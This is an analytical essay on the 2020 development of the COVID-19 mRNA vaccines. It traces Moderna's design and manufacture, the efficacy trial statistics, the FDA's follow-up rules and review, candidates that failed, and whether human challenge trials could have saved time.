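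Moderna had already tested this method in people. According to Watson, more than 1,500 healthy volunteers had enrolled in trials of its earlier mRNA vaccines by May 2020, at doses of up to 400 micrograms, four times the dose Moderna eventually chose for COVID-19. All of these trials were small. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*, a review from March 2020, noted that no mRNA vaccine had reached the market, so checking the safety of one might take longer. People knew that the method produced antibodies and was tolerable, but not whether it prevented disease.

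Finally, Moderna and the NIH already worked together. They had collaborated on Zika and MERS and were preparing a trial of a Nipah vaccine. In early January Bancel read about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan and emailed Graham, who answered, "If it's a coronavirus, we know what to do" (Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*). Their years of shared data probably helped more than their existing contracts, because no one could have produced that data in a week. Companies and academic laboratories usually take months to negotiate a contract, but at the end of January Johnson & Johnson's drug company, Janssen, and a Boston laboratory signed one in six days.

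### The 63 days to the first injection

Moderna's vaccine began as a drill. On 10 January Graham suggested to Hamilton Bennett, who ran the company's vaccine program, that they use the new virus to test how fast they could respond if a dangerous one appeared. Her team started on 13 January. The following week, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, two infectious disease experts showed Bancel unpublished data from their contacts in China. He looked up flights out of Wuhan, saw how many cities they reached, and asked the company to make the vaccine for real. Some executives hesitated because the work would disrupt a young company with nothing on the market, and other firms had lost money on vaccines for outbreaks that faded. They eventually agreed, and on 23 January CEPI announced that it would fund the first batch.

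Better foresight could have helped most here. On a conference call on 29 January, representatives of the large drug companies said it was too soon and they wanted to see how the outbreak developed. Some of the evidence that had alarmed Bancel was private, but the flight schedules were public. A forecaster those companies trusted might have persuaded several of them to start in January.

Moderna's first estimate was 120 days to a finished vaccine, against ten months for its Zika vaccine, which had been its record. The team worked in shifts around the clock, canceled weekends and kept revising the estimate downward. Boston Magazine gives dates that allow a breakdown of the time from the final design to the first injection:

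| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Work or waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making the batch | 13 January to 7 February | 25 | Work |
| Testing and releasing it | 7 to 24 February | 17 | Mostly waiting |
| FDA decision after the batch shipped | 24 February to 2 March | 7 | Waiting, for Moderna |
| Recruiting volunteers and preparing to inject them | 2 to 16 March | 14 | Work |

Manufacturing the vaccine meant turning a sequence in a computer file into filled vials. Corbett and colleagues describe the procedure for the doses they gave to mice. Technicians start with DNA that carries the chosen sequence. One enzyme copies the DNA into RNA, and another adds a chemical cap to the front end. The technicians purify the RNA, mix it with the lipids in an acidic solution so that particles form, neutralize the acid, filter the result and freeze it. Making doses for people involves stricter rules,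 with records and checks at each stage.

The sterility test took 14 of the 17 days that followed. Moderna could not shorten it, and if the batch had been contaminated, the team would have had to throw it out and start again. If everything except the manufacture and the sterility test had been instant, the first injection would have come on 21 February, 24 days sooner. Some of those 24 days look avoidable. Recruiters in Seattle started looking for volunteers only after the FDA had approved the trial, and they could perhaps have lined people up in February. But even an instant answer from the FDA would have saved only a week.

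The table omits the animal tests because Moderna did not hold back the human batch for them. The mice got the vaccine in early February, and researchers confirmed their immune response about two weeks later. Waiting for that result would have added roughly five weeks.

The mouse experiments that tested protection took longer. Corbett and colleagues gave mice two injections three weeks apart and exposed them to the virus five weeks after the second, so they could not have had results before the end of March even with no other delays. Two doses of one microgram kept the virus out of the lungs in all the mice and out of the nose in six of seven. Mice given a dose too small to protect them showed no sign of worsened disease. People had already received the vaccine by the time these results came. The FDA had relied on earlier data to let the human trial begin without complete animal tests, and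 some scientists criticized it for this. The first volunteer, Jennifer Haller, signed a form stating that the animal tests were incomplete.

The decision looks sound, given what the MERS experiments had shown. It saved weeks, and it required both the earlier research and a regulator willing to rely on that research.

### Did anyone have the vaccine in January?

In December 2020, The Week's *Coronavirus* repeated New York Magazine's claim that Moderna had had an effective vaccine since January. By this account, the researchers had taken "all of one weekend" to design it, before China had admitted that the virus spread between people. Others have since shortened this to "we had the vaccine in January", and some add that waiting the rest of the year was a policy choice and not a scientific necessity.

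Moderna settled on the vaccine's sequence on 13 January, and the FDA authorized it on 18 December, unchanged after the trials. The months in between were spent making the vaccine, testing it and deciding about it, and a better sequence would not have sped up any of that work. Anyone who trusted Graham's judgment in January could have started building factories that month.

But the sequence could not protect anyone until it was made into a vaccine. According to Gigafact's *Did Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days*, the first vials were not ready until 7 February and did not leave the plant until the 24th. Even then there was only one batch, intended for a small safety trial.

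A vaccine also needs a dose and a schedule, which Moderna did not have in January. The phase 1 trial compared 25, 100 and 250 micrograms. Fewer than half of the volunteers had measurable antibodies that could block the virus after one injection, but all of them did after two. Three of the 14 people who received the second injection at the highest dose had severe reactions. Watson's slides still assumed 50 micrograms in May, but the phase 3 trial used 100, which halved the number of people a factory could supply. Rushing out single injections in March, or choosing the largest dose to make sure the vaccine worked, would have produced a worse vaccine with the same sequence.

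The most serious objection is that nobody could tell in January which vaccine to use. On the day that CEPI announced its support for Moderna, it also announced funding for vaccines from the University of Queensland and Inovio, a Pennsylvania company. Both groups could also design a vaccine quickly from the genome, so if the world had Moderna's vaccine in January, it had theirs too, but neither was ever authorized in the United States. The RSV trial had also shown that a vaccine could make the disease worse.

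It is fair to say that there was a vaccine candidate worth betting on in January. That is a much stronger argument for making doses early, at the risk of throwing them away, than for skipping the trials. Finding out that the designers had got it right the first time was also an intellectual problem, which they solved only in November, by experiment. The two days therefore don't prove that intelligence was plentiful in 2020, as people often claim.

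### Research on a family already judged dangerous

The design was quick because researchers had applied their intelligence years earlier to coronaviruses, a family that had already caused two deadly outbreaks. Graham and McLellan had the good judgment to study this family. When McLellan and Ward applied for a grant in 2016, one reviewer wrote that the significance of developing a vaccine against all coronaviruses "may not be high", but they managed to do the research anyway.

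It is harder to judge how much stabilizing the spike's shape mattered. McLellan told VUMC that without the change the vaccines might have been somewhat less effective, but that it "wouldn't be the difference between having a vaccine and not having a vaccine." The AstraZeneca and Russian Sputnik V vaccines lacked the change and still worked. SARS-CoV-2 was a fairly easy target, unlike HIV, and even an unmodified spike provokes a decent immune response. With RSV, the protein's shape determined whether the antibodies were useful or nearly useless. The decade of work on fusion proteins was therefore a kind of insurance against a harder target than SARS-CoV-2. The work on mRNA and its manufacture probably saved more time in 2020.

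Corbett and colleagues argue for repeating the approach by studying one or two members of each virus family closely enough that the results apply to the rest. They count 24 other families that infect people. AI could contribute more to this work than it could have in January 2020. Much of the work on RSV was building a hundred variants to find three stable ones, and software can now narrow such a list before lab work begins. The web server Proscan, for example, suggests where to put prolines in a protein of known structure. Researchers would still have to test the results in animals, and someone would have to fund work on viruses that may never cause an outbreak.

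Even a finished vaccine design can go unused for years. Moderna's Zika vaccine showed promise, the Associated Press reported, but progress slowed after the outbreak faded. Researchers learned how to build the COVID-19 vaccine from a MERS spike design that dates from 2017, yet *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* (2026) notes that no MERS vaccine has been approved. Since 2012, MERS has killed 947 people out of 2,627 confirmed cases. With roughly 200 cases a year, a manufacturer would have few customers, and an ordinary efficacy trial could run for many years before enough participants fell ill.

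## The efficacy trials and the US authorization

Unlike MERS, COVID-19 was common enough for an ordinary efficacy trial, but Moderna still took 245 days to go from its first injection to its first efficacy result. Part of that time was due to biology and a good deal more to recruitment. The FDA's rules mattered mainly in the last weeks.

### Why 151 people had to fall ill

If *a* of *n*₁ vaccinated people in a trial fall ill, and *b* of *n*₀ people on placebo, then

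efficacy = 1 − (*a*/*n*₁) / (*b*/*n*₀)

When the groups are the same size, this is just 1 − *a*/*b*, which is how Moderna's 11 cases against 185 give 94.1%. (In its briefing on the vaccine, the FDA (2020) used a refinement that allows for when each person fell ill, and got the same figure.)

The simpler formula does not include the number of participants. The reliability of the result depends on the number of cases, and Moderna planned its final analysis once 151 people had fallen ill. The FDA wanted a measured efficacy of at least 50%, and enough cases to be confident that the true figure was above 30%. If a vaccine were only 30% effective, 151 cases would split on average into 62 vaccinated people and 89 on placebo. At 60%, the split would be 43 to 108. These numbers typically vary by about six through chance, so a 60% effective vaccine would pass the test about nine times in ten. With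 75 cases, it would pass only about six times in ten.

How long this takes depends on how fast people catch the virus. Suppose each group has 15,000 people, the vaccine is 60% effective, and 0.5% of the placebo group falls ill each month. That makes 75 cases a month on placebo and 30 among the vaccinated, so the 151st case comes after about six weeks. If only 0.1% of the placebo group falls ill each month, there are 21 cases a month in all and the wait is about seven months. With *n* people per group, a monthly placebo rate *r*, efficacy *v* and a target of *E* cases, the earlier rough formula for the wait becomes, in months,

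*E* / (*n* × *r* × (2 − *v*))

A more effective vaccine takes longer to reach the target number of cases, because fewer vaccinated people fall ill. At 95% efficacy and a case rate of 0.5% a month in the placebo group, reaching 151 cases takes about eight weeks instead of six. Interim analyses can shorten the wait. An independent panel reviews the results after a smaller number of cases, fixed in advance, and can declare success if few enough of them are in the vaccinated group. Moderna planned interim analyses at 53 and 106 cases. Early analyses require stronger evidence, because each additional analysis adds another chance of a false positive.

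Moderna's placebo group fell ill at a little over 0.5% a month up to early November, and the rate was rising steeply. The trial had 95 cases by 7 November, after two months, and 196 by 21 November. It finished quickly because the American epidemic was out of control. A trial of the same size in South Korea, which kept infections low, would have taken far longer.

### The Pfizer and Moderna results

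Pfizer and the German company BioNTech began the large stage of their mRNA vaccine trial on 27 July, the same day as Moderna. The FDA's (2020) briefing on the vaccine describes a trial of about 44,000 people. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), a group at the University of Washington, counted 152 sites in six countries, 130 of them in the United States.

| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
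| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | about 44,000 | about 30,400 |
| Sites | 152 in six countries | 99 in the United States |
| Doses | two of 30 micrograms, 21 days apart | two of 100 micrograms, 28 days apart |
| Cases counted from | 7 days after the second dose | 14 days after the second dose |
| First analysis | 94 cases, efficacy over 90% | 95 cases (5 against 90), 94.5% |
| Final analysis | 170 cases (8 against 162), 95.0% | 196 cases (11 against 185), 94.1% |
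| First result announced | 9 November | 16 November |
| Application to the FDA | 20 November | 30 November |
| Authorization | 11 December | 18 December |

Moderna's first count found 5 COVID-19 cases in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group. If the vaccine had been only 30% effective, a split that lopsided would have occurred by chance less than once in a trillion trials. All 30 severe cases in the final analysis were in the placebo group. The evidence for people aged 65 and over was less certain, with a measured efficacy of 86.4% and a plausible range from 61% to 96%.

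Hardly anyone had expected figures this high. Anthony Fauci, the country's best-known infectious disease official, had said he would settle for 70 to 75% efficacy, according to The Week's *Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine over 90 percent effective in interim analysis*. At 75% efficacy, the trials would have found about five times as many cases among the vaccinated as they did.

### Where the 245 days went

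Moderna started its phase 3 trial 133 days after its first injection. It first needed antibody and safety results from phase 1 after the second dose, a safety report from phase 2 and results from animals (Miller (2020), in *mRNA-1273 Clinical Development Program*, a presentation for Moderna). The last of the original 45 volunteers got a first injection on 14 April. With 28 days until the second dose and another 14 for antibodies to build up, the phase 1 blood samples could have been complete by about 26 May. In the remaining two months, Moderna ran the first part of phase 2, settled the dose, finished the trial plan and signed up clinics.

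Pfizer covered the same stretch in about three months, compared with Moderna's four and a half. It gave its first injections in late April, compared two vaccine candidates at several doses, and put all the phases into one trial plan that it expanded in stages. Pfizer was a huge company with long experience of such trials, while Moderna had never run a phase 3 trial. With Pfizer's organization, Moderna could perhaps have saved a month.

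Moderna's phase 3 trial then took 112 days to produce a result. No cases counted during the first 42 days, because participants had to wait 28 days for the second dose and another 14 for immunity to develop. Cases accumulated over the next 61 days, and confirming them, showing them to the panel and announcing the result took nine more. Pfizer's schedule shortened the initial wait from 42 days to 28.

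The 61 days would have been shorter if recruitment had been faster. Moderna did not finish enrolling until 22 October, so by the first analysis many participants had contributed little or no data. Its 99 clinics had to enroll about 307 people each. At 20 a day, a clinic would have finished in three working weeks, but enrollment took twelve. This was partly deliberate, because Moderna slowed enrollment in September to recruit more people from minority groups, which the virus had hit hard. Miller describes a committee that reviewed the enrollment figures by race and ethnicity every week.

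If all the participants had received their first injection on 27 July, then at 0.5% a month the first 53 cases would have come by the end of September. Fewer Americans were catching the virus in September than in November, so early to mid-October is more realistic. That would still have been about a month before the actual result.

Spending more on recruitment would have been worth it for society. In Asterisk, Więcek puts the expected cost of a phase 3 tuberculosis vaccine trial at $550 million. In late 2020, he and other economists valued the projected supply of COVID-19 vaccines at $17 trillion, or $5,800 per course, while manufacturers were charging $6 to $40. On those figures, even paying for twice as many clinics would have been worthwhile. But the companies could collect only a small fraction of that value, so they had less reason than the public to pay for faster recruitment. Trained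 clinic staff are also hard to find at short notice.

AI could have taken over some of the desk work. Więcek notes that just cleaning the data from a large trial can normally take months. Better forecasts of where infections would rise would also have helped, because doubling the rate of illness halves the wait. Nurses would still have been needed to give the injections and take the blood samples and swabs.

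### Pfizer's dropped analysis

Pfizer originally planned to first analyze its trial results after 32 cases. To succeed at that point, the vaccine would have needed an efficacy of at least 76.9%, the journal Science reported. That means no more than six of the 32 cases could have been among the vaccinated. A vaccine as effective as Pfizer's turned out to be would have had a more than 99% chance of passing.

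Outside experts thought 32 cases too few, and the FDA strongly recommended a change. Ugur Sahin, who runs BioNTech, had wanted the early analysis because he feared that getting from 32 cases to 62 would take months. By mid-October, cases in the trial had risen from one or two a day to ten or more, so waiting for 62 would take only days and give a firmer answer. The companies agreed to drop the 32-case analysis.

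While Pfizer negotiated the new plan, it stopped testing swabs from symptomatic participants and stored them instead. Confirming a 32nd case would have obliged it to do the analysis it was trying to cancel. The FDA approved the change on 3 November, the day of the presidential election. Fortune (2020) reported that by the time Pfizer had caught up on the testing, there were 94 cases, which the panel saw on 8 November.

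President Trump accused Pfizer, the FDA and the Democrats of holding back the news until he had lost. Both companies denied it, and Science found no evidence that politics played a part. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) later wrote to Philip Dormitzer, Pfizer's former head of vaccine research, about his conversation with a lawyer at GSK, another drug company. According to the committee, he said that Pfizer's three most senior researchers were involved in a decision to slow the testing until after the election. Dormitzer has said that his comments were misinterpreted (Aboulenein and Erman, for Reuters). The allegation is secondhand and the stored swabs have an ordinary explanation, but the pause did delay the result, perhaps by a week or two.

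It almost certainly did not delay the vaccine. When Pfizer announced its result on 9 November, it also said it would not have the safety data the FDA wanted until the third week of the month (Pfizer). Even with an efficacy result in October, Pfizer would have had to wait for the same data.

### The two-month rule

In October 2020, the FDA published guidance requesting two months of follow-up on half the participants. It explained that side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months would catch them. It also worried that early protection might fade quickly, and considered two months the shortest period that could give some confidence that the protection lasted.

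Officials were also thinking about public trust. Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might arrive by election day, and in Pew Research Center polls the share of Americans who said they would take one fell from 72% in May to 51% in September. The White House tried to block the guidance, but the FDA issued it anyway, which in practice ruled out an application before the election.

Więcek criticizes the rule on two grounds. It ignored the size of the trial, although half of 44,000 people provides much more evidence than half of 30,000. It also made the interim analyses largely pointless, since the trials would now run until November whatever the early results were. A company that enlarged its trial late risked delaying the date when half the participants reached two months of follow-up.

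The FDA did not apply the rule rigidly. By 14 November, only 43.9% of the people who had received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial had completed two months of follow-up. The FDA accepted a median that excluded late enrollees and was calculated over about 38,000 participants. Moderna applied with a median follow-up of seven weeks and sent data with a median of nine weeks on 7 December, during the review.

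The rule delayed Pfizer's application by 11 days, counting from the announcement of its result. Without the rule, and if Pfizer had also kept the 32-case analysis and gone on testing swabs, it might have applied in late October, three or four weeks earlier than it did. That is probably the longest delay that the rule and the dropped analysis together could have caused.

The extra follow-up could find only a limited range of problems. The FDA separately asked for at least one month of follow-up on well over 3,000 people, so the rule mainly added a second month. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular harm, statisticians can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one in 5,000. A trial of this size cannot reliably detect rarer harms, however long it lasts. Doctors recognized the heart inflammation that mRNA vaccines occasionally cause in young men only after millions of people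 had been vaccinated. On fading protection, *Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine at Completion of Blinded Phase* reports 93.2% efficacy after a median follow-up of 5.3 months, with 55 cases in the vaccine group and 744 in the placebo group. The second month revealed nothing that would have changed the decision, but nobody could have known that in October, and these were the first mRNA vaccines that any regulator had considered for general use.

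### From application to authorization

The FDA took 21 days to authorize Pfizer's vaccine and 18 to authorize Moderna's. Britain authorized Pfizer's on 2 December, nine days before the United States. Canada had also authorized it by 10 December, when about two dozen of the FDA's outside advisers debated the vaccine in a public livestream. Ahmed (2020), reporting for AFP, wrote that no other regulator matched this openness and that the outcome was not seriously in doubt.

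MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), use this meeting as an example of institutions failing to keep up with events. The meeting took place almost a month after Pfizer announced its results, and they suggest that one reason was a requirement to give at least 15 days' public notice. The requirement does not explain the whole wait. The FDA announced the meeting on 20 November, so it could have met on 5 December. If it had announced a date on 9 November, when the first result came out, it could have met around the 24th, although the staff would have had only a few days with the full application.

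The staff used the time to check the companies' data and manufacturing records. For Moderna, the FDA verified the interim results thoroughly but accepted the final ones with less checking because they agreed with the interim results. Much of this work is reading and statistics, and current AI systems could probably do most of it in a day or two. But a faster review would not have shortened the notice period for the meeting. The meeting also provided transparency, which Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, said was critical for public confidence in the vaccines (*FDA Announces Advisory Committee Meeting to Discuss COVID-19 Vaccine Candidate* (2020)).

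Critics point to the number of people dying in the meantime. Więcek puts deaths in 2020 at over 10,000 a day worldwide, and cites an estimate that the entire American vaccine program would have paid for itself if it had shortened the pandemic by 12 hours. Based on the death counts in the FDA's two briefings, around 3,000 people a day were dying in the United States in early December, or about 63,000 in three weeks. Earlier authorization would have prevented only a fraction of these deaths, because there were few doses and they take time to work. If it had prevented a tenth as many, it would have saved about 6,000 lives.

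But if the faster process had deterred 1% of the roughly 55 million Americans over 65 from getting vaccinated, 550,000 more people would have gone unprotected. If 30% of them later caught the virus and 4% of the infected died, about 6,600 people would have died, enough to cancel the gain. These numbers are rough, and nobody knows whether three weeks of visible caution changed anyone's mind. But willingness to be vaccinated had just fallen by 21 percentage points, so the FDA's concern was reasonable. The easiest delays to cut were those that did nothing for public trust, such as the days lost because the meeting date had not been set in advance.

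### The candidates that failed

The trials were needed because other vaccine candidates that also seemed promising on paper did not work out. The successful trials look unnecessary only in hindsight.

CureVac, a German company, made an mRNA vaccine that encoded the same stabilized spike as Moderna's and delivered it in similar fat particles. *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* lists its efficacy as 48.2%, just under the FDA's minimum. CureVac used ordinary RNA building blocks instead of the altered ones that Karikó and Weissman introduced, and it chose a dose of 12 micrograms. New variants had also spread by the time of its trial. The dose and the building blocks probably explain most of the gap between CureVac's efficacy and Moderna's, but serious scientists disagreed about these choices before the trial.

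Merck, one of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, gave up both of its candidates in January 2021 after they produced weaker immune responses in phase 1 than an ordinary infection did. One of them used the same carrier virus as Merck's successful Ebola vaccine.

On 11 December, the day the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine, two other vaccines had setbacks. One, from the University of Queensland, used a fragment of an HIV protein as a clamp to hold the spike protein in shape. The fragment was harmless, but volunteers developed antibodies to it and then tested positive on some HIV tests. The researchers had known this could happen but thought it unlikely. The vaccine seemed safe and produced a good immune response, but Australia dropped it because the false positives would have damaged trust and disrupted HIV testing.

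The same day, Sanofi and GSK announced a delay of several months. Older volunteers had responded poorly because they had received too little antigen. An impure reagent in the laboratory test had made the vaccine look more concentrated than it was.

AstraZeneca also made a measuring mistake, which gave many of its British volunteers a half dose for their first injection. Efficacy was 90% in this group and 62% in people who got two full doses. The company could not explain the difference, and the confusion hurt its credibility with American regulators, who never authorized the vaccine. Więcek notes that the half dose had not produced significantly different immune responses. The longer gap between doses in that group later turned out to be the more likely reason for the better result.

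More intelligence would have helped with some of these failures. A careful checker, human or AI, might well have caught the two dosing errors, because both came from measurements that someone could have repeated by another method. Avoiding the HIV problem required better judgment about a known risk. CureVac's and Merck's disappointing results depended on how the human immune system responds, and the developers had little choice but to find that out by trying the vaccines in people.

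### How good a prediction would have to be

Suppose that in July 2020 a model had predicted Moderna's efficacy perfectly, and that the FDA had believed it. If nothing else had changed, the vaccine would have arrived no sooner. The data behind the first efficacy result ran to 7 November, but the safety data reached a median of two months only on 25 November. The wait for infections overlapped with the wait for safety, and the wait for safety was longer. (In a slower epidemic it would have been the other way round.)

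The prediction could have saved time only by changing other decisions. If the FDA had known the benefit, it might have accepted a shorter follow-up for people in their eighties, for whom the virus was most dangerous. Researchers could also have skipped the placebo group and vaccinated all 30,000 participants, which would have doubled the number of people they could check for side effects.

The model would not need to predict efficacy very precisely, since the FDA's bar was 50%. But it would have to distinguish CureVac's vaccine from Moderna's, although both encode the same protein. If 60 of 100 candidates worked and the model classified nine in ten correctly, it would pass 54 good vaccines and four bad ones, so about one in 15 of the vaccines it passed would not work. That might be acceptable in a pandemic, as long as somebody kept measuring whether the vaccine worked and was willing to withdraw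 it if it didn't.

The standard for safety is much higher. A vaccine that seriously harmed one person in 5,000 would harm 40,000 if 200 million people took it. To replace a trial, a model would have to predict harms that rare in people of every age and state of health, and it could learn to do so only from data on large numbers of people who had already received similar vaccines. It would probably still be better to inject tens of thousands of volunteers and follow them for six to eight weeks.

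By the summer of 2020, the one useful clue to a vaccine's efficacy was how its antibody levels compared with those of people who had recovered from COVID-19. Miller put Moderna's in the upper half of the range for recovered patients. CureVac's later came out about level with them, and Merck's fell below. That order matches how the vaccines turned out. Laboratories measured antibodies in different ways, but a good forecaster could have used the comparison to rank the vaccines months before the trials ended, though not to tell 70% efficacy from 95%.

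The trials turned this clue into evidence regulators could use. Researchers compared blood samples from two groups of vaccinated people, those who later fell ill and those who stayed well. In Moderna's trial, they estimated efficacy at about 78% for people with a low level of virus-blocking antibodies, 91% for those with ten times as much, and 96% for those with a hundred times as much. This gave researchers the correlate of protection they had lacked in 2020.

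Antibody data have already replaced some efficacy trials. When Pfizer applied to vaccinate children aged 5 to 11, it compared their antibodies one month after the second dose with those of people aged 16 to 25 from the original trial. The FDA's *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee Meeting October 26, 2021* (2021) describes effectiveness as inferred from this comparison, supplemented by a count of 19 cases. In August 2022 the FDA authorized boosters against new variants based on antibody results from a related version and tests in mice, before anyone had completed a human trial of the exact product.

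Such shortcuts work because earlier trials showed which antibody levels are associated with protection against this virus in people given vaccines built on this protein. They are less reliable for a vaccine that works mainly through other parts of the immune system. For a virus from a family that nobody has studied, researchers would again have no known correlate of protection, and would have to either deliberately infect volunteers or wait for people to fall ill.

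## Human challenge trials, and vaccines authorized before efficacy results

In 2020 there were two obvious ways to avoid waiting for trial participants to catch the virus. Researchers could infect volunteers on purpose, or governments could start vaccinating before the efficacy results came in. Neither needed a scientific breakthrough. Britain eventually infected volunteers, but too late to test a vaccine that way. Russia and China started vaccinating before they had efficacy results.

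### The proposal to infect volunteers

Two weeks after Moderna's first injection, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 31 March 2020) proposed testing vaccine efficacy with a human challenge trial instead of an ordinary phase 3 trial. Researchers would first give small amounts of virus to a few unvaccinated volunteers, to find a dose that infects most people without making them sicker than an ordinary infection would. They would then give about 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 either the vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to develop, and expose them all to the virus. The volunteers would stay in isolation until they could no longer infect anyone, and researchers would measure their viral load at least daily. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people, including the old and the sick, would get it to test mainly its safety.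 The ordinary trials would go ahead in the meantime.

A challenge trial can be small because nearly everyone on placebo gets infected. Moderna's trial needed 30,000 people because so few of them caught the virus each month. If a challenge infects 90% of unvaccinated people, 50 people on placebo produce 45 infections within days. Among 50 vaccinated people, there would be about three infections if the vaccine were 94% effective. There would be about 22 if it were 50% effective, and even a gap that large would almost never occur by chance. Testing Moderna's vaccine this way would have taken about ten weeks: four between doses, two for immunity to develop and four to watch the infections run their course.

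Finding volunteers was easy. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit founded in 2020 to campaign for these trials, had signed up 38,659 people from 166 countries by early 2021, according to the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*. Więcek, who advises 1Day Sooner, writes in Asterisk that two of the major vaccine makers looked into the idea, but regulators showed no real willingness to approve a vaccine on challenge trial data. The FDA had already licensed the cholera vaccine Vaxchora using a challenge trial as the evidence of efficacy, as *Controlled Human Infection to Speed Up SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine Development* notes.

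### The ethical objections

By convention, researchers infect people only with diseases that clear up on their own or that doctors can cure. Antibiotics work against cholera, but no comparable treatment existed for COVID-19. *Human Challenge Studies Are Unlikely to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020), a letter replying to the proposal, cited this convention, and the bioethicist Ruth Macklin made the same objection, according to The Hastings Center's *Accepting the Challenge*. Experts convened by the WHO were more open to the idea, but Levine, Abdullah and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group* that such a study would be daunting to set up, partly because no treatment could stop a mild case from becoming severe.

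Researchers had departed from the convention before. Lambkin-Williams and DeVincenzo (2020), in *A COVID-19 human viral challenge model. Learning from experience*, describe setting up challenge trials for RSV in the early 2000s, when it had no effective treatment. However, RSV is usually mild in healthy adults, which weakens the precedent.

The risk of death was small too. Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated later in 2020 that about one in 10,000 infected 25-year-olds died. If 100 volunteers of that age had all caught the virus, the chance that any of them died would have been about 1%, and lower if they had been screened for health problems. Kidney donors accept a higher risk than each volunteer would have faced, and Eyal and colleagues compare the volunteers to organ donors and volunteer firefighters. The risk of lasting illness was harder to estimate, since nobody in 2020 knew how the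 virus affected people after a year.

Eyal and colleagues also argued that the trial would add little to many volunteers' risk because they would catch the virus anyway, especially if they came from places where it was spreading fast. This undercuts the case for the trial, because ordinary trials also finish quickly in those places, so deliberately infecting volunteers saves less time. A challenge trial saves the most time where the virus is rare, but volunteers there would probably have escaped infection without it. AVAC's *Statement on Human Challenge Studies for COVID-19 Vaccine Development* takes a similar position. It finds no ethical justification for these trials without detailed evidence that they would speed up a vaccine, with the possible exception of a worldwide fall in infections that made ordinary trials impossible.

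Consent raises further problems. The Prindle Institute points out that people are bad at judging very small probabilities, and that the poor might volunteer because they need the money. 1Day Sooner's volunteers did not expect to be paid, and careful screening can address much of the remaining concern. It is harder to tell whether the trials would have helped anyone. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, says volunteers should take the risk only if there is some expectation that the vaccine will then reach people. So the ethical argument depends largely on how much time a challenge trial would have saved.

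### How much time it would have saved

Supporters of human challenge trials provided some of the strongest evidence that a trial would have come too late. Nguyen, Bakerlee and colleagues, nearly all members of 1Day Sooner's research arm, wrote in May 2020 that challenge trials were unlikely to help any vaccine already in phase 1, as Moderna's and Pfizer's were (*Evaluating use cases for human challenge trials in accelerating SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development*, 2021).

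Preparing for the trial took longer than running it. Researchers needed a stock of live virus made to pharmaceutical standards, and only a handful of manufacturers in the United States and Britain could make one. Finding a manufacturer and materials takes one to two months, growing the virus takes several weeks, and testing the finished stock usually takes three to four months. Finding the right dose takes another two to six months, because researchers infect a few people at a time and watch each group for weeks before raising the dose. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that the preparations would take eight months in all at maximum speed. Beds were also scarce, since isolation units for influenza trials typically have fewer than 40. A trial with 100 people would have needed several units or several rounds.

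If work had started on 1 April, the day after the proposal appeared, researchers could have begun infecting vaccinated volunteers around 1 December, after efficacy results for both mRNA vaccines were out. If it had started on 1 February, and the volunteers had been vaccinated while researchers finished the dose-finding, the challenge trial's result would have come at the end of October, about a week before Pfizer's.

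Researchers could have run a faster but riskier trial by letting infected volunteers mix with vaccinated ones instead of manufacturing the virus. Więcek mentions this option, but researchers can't control the dose in such a trial, so a regulator who hesitated over a measured dose would probably not have preferred it.

Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, simulated how a challenge trial's preparation time affects its benefit. They compared a 250-person challenge trial with a 30,000-person trial with monthly checks of its results that could end it early, both starting on 1 August 2020. In one of their main scenarios, people become more careful when deaths rise, the vaccine is 50% effective, and the country gives ten million doses a day, far more than it ever gave in reality.

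| Preparation for the challenge trial | Authorization, compared with the ordinary trial | US deaths, compared with the ordinary trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | about a month sooner | about 8,000 fewer |
| 60 days | about the same time | about 1,300 more |
| 90 days | about a month later | about 8,000 more |
| 120 days | about two months later | about 13,000 more |

The challenge trial is worth running only if it can be ready in just under two months, and Nguyen and colleagues expected preparation to take eight. If restrictions keep infections low, the challenge trial is a month faster even after 90 days of preparation, but it prevents only about 500 deaths because so little virus is circulating.

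The real trials also went faster than Berry and colleagues assumed. They allowed 120 days for the application and the FDA's review, but Moderna's took 32. Excluding that stage, their fastest challenge trial would take 101 days to produce an efficacy result, compared with 112 days for Moderna's phase 3 trial.

An earlier efficacy result would not have been enough for authorization, because the FDA also wanted two months of safety data. Suppose, optimistically, that a challenge trial of Moderna's vaccine had begun on 27 July with everything ready, and that 3,000 other people had received the vaccine that week. The efficacy result would have come in early October and the two months of safety data by the end of that month, so Moderna could have applied about a month before it did. But the FDA might well have asked for more safety data, because 3,000 people are enough to rule out only harms that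 affect more than about one in 1,000, while the actual trial could rule out harms five times rarer.

The need to extrapolate to older people would have been another reason to ask for more evidence. A trial in young volunteers would have shown that the vaccine protects the young, but most of the people dying were old, and vaccines often work less well in older people. Eyal and colleagues proposed checking whether older people developed similar antibodies. That check can catch serious problems, as it did when Sanofi's older volunteers responded poorly, but in 2020 nobody knew what level of antibodies was enough to protect someone. A challenge trial could have helped to find out, though mostly for mild infections. Nguyen and colleagues warn that some vaccines prevent severe disease better than mild disease, and a challenge trial might have made such a vaccine look useless.

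The Prindle Institute cites a study that put the time lost at one to eight months, and the years of life that could have been saved at 720,000 to 5.76 million. Moderna's vaccine, authorized on 18 December, could not have been ready eight months earlier, because on 18 April the first volunteers had only just started getting their second injections. A well-prepared challenge trial could have saved about a month at most.

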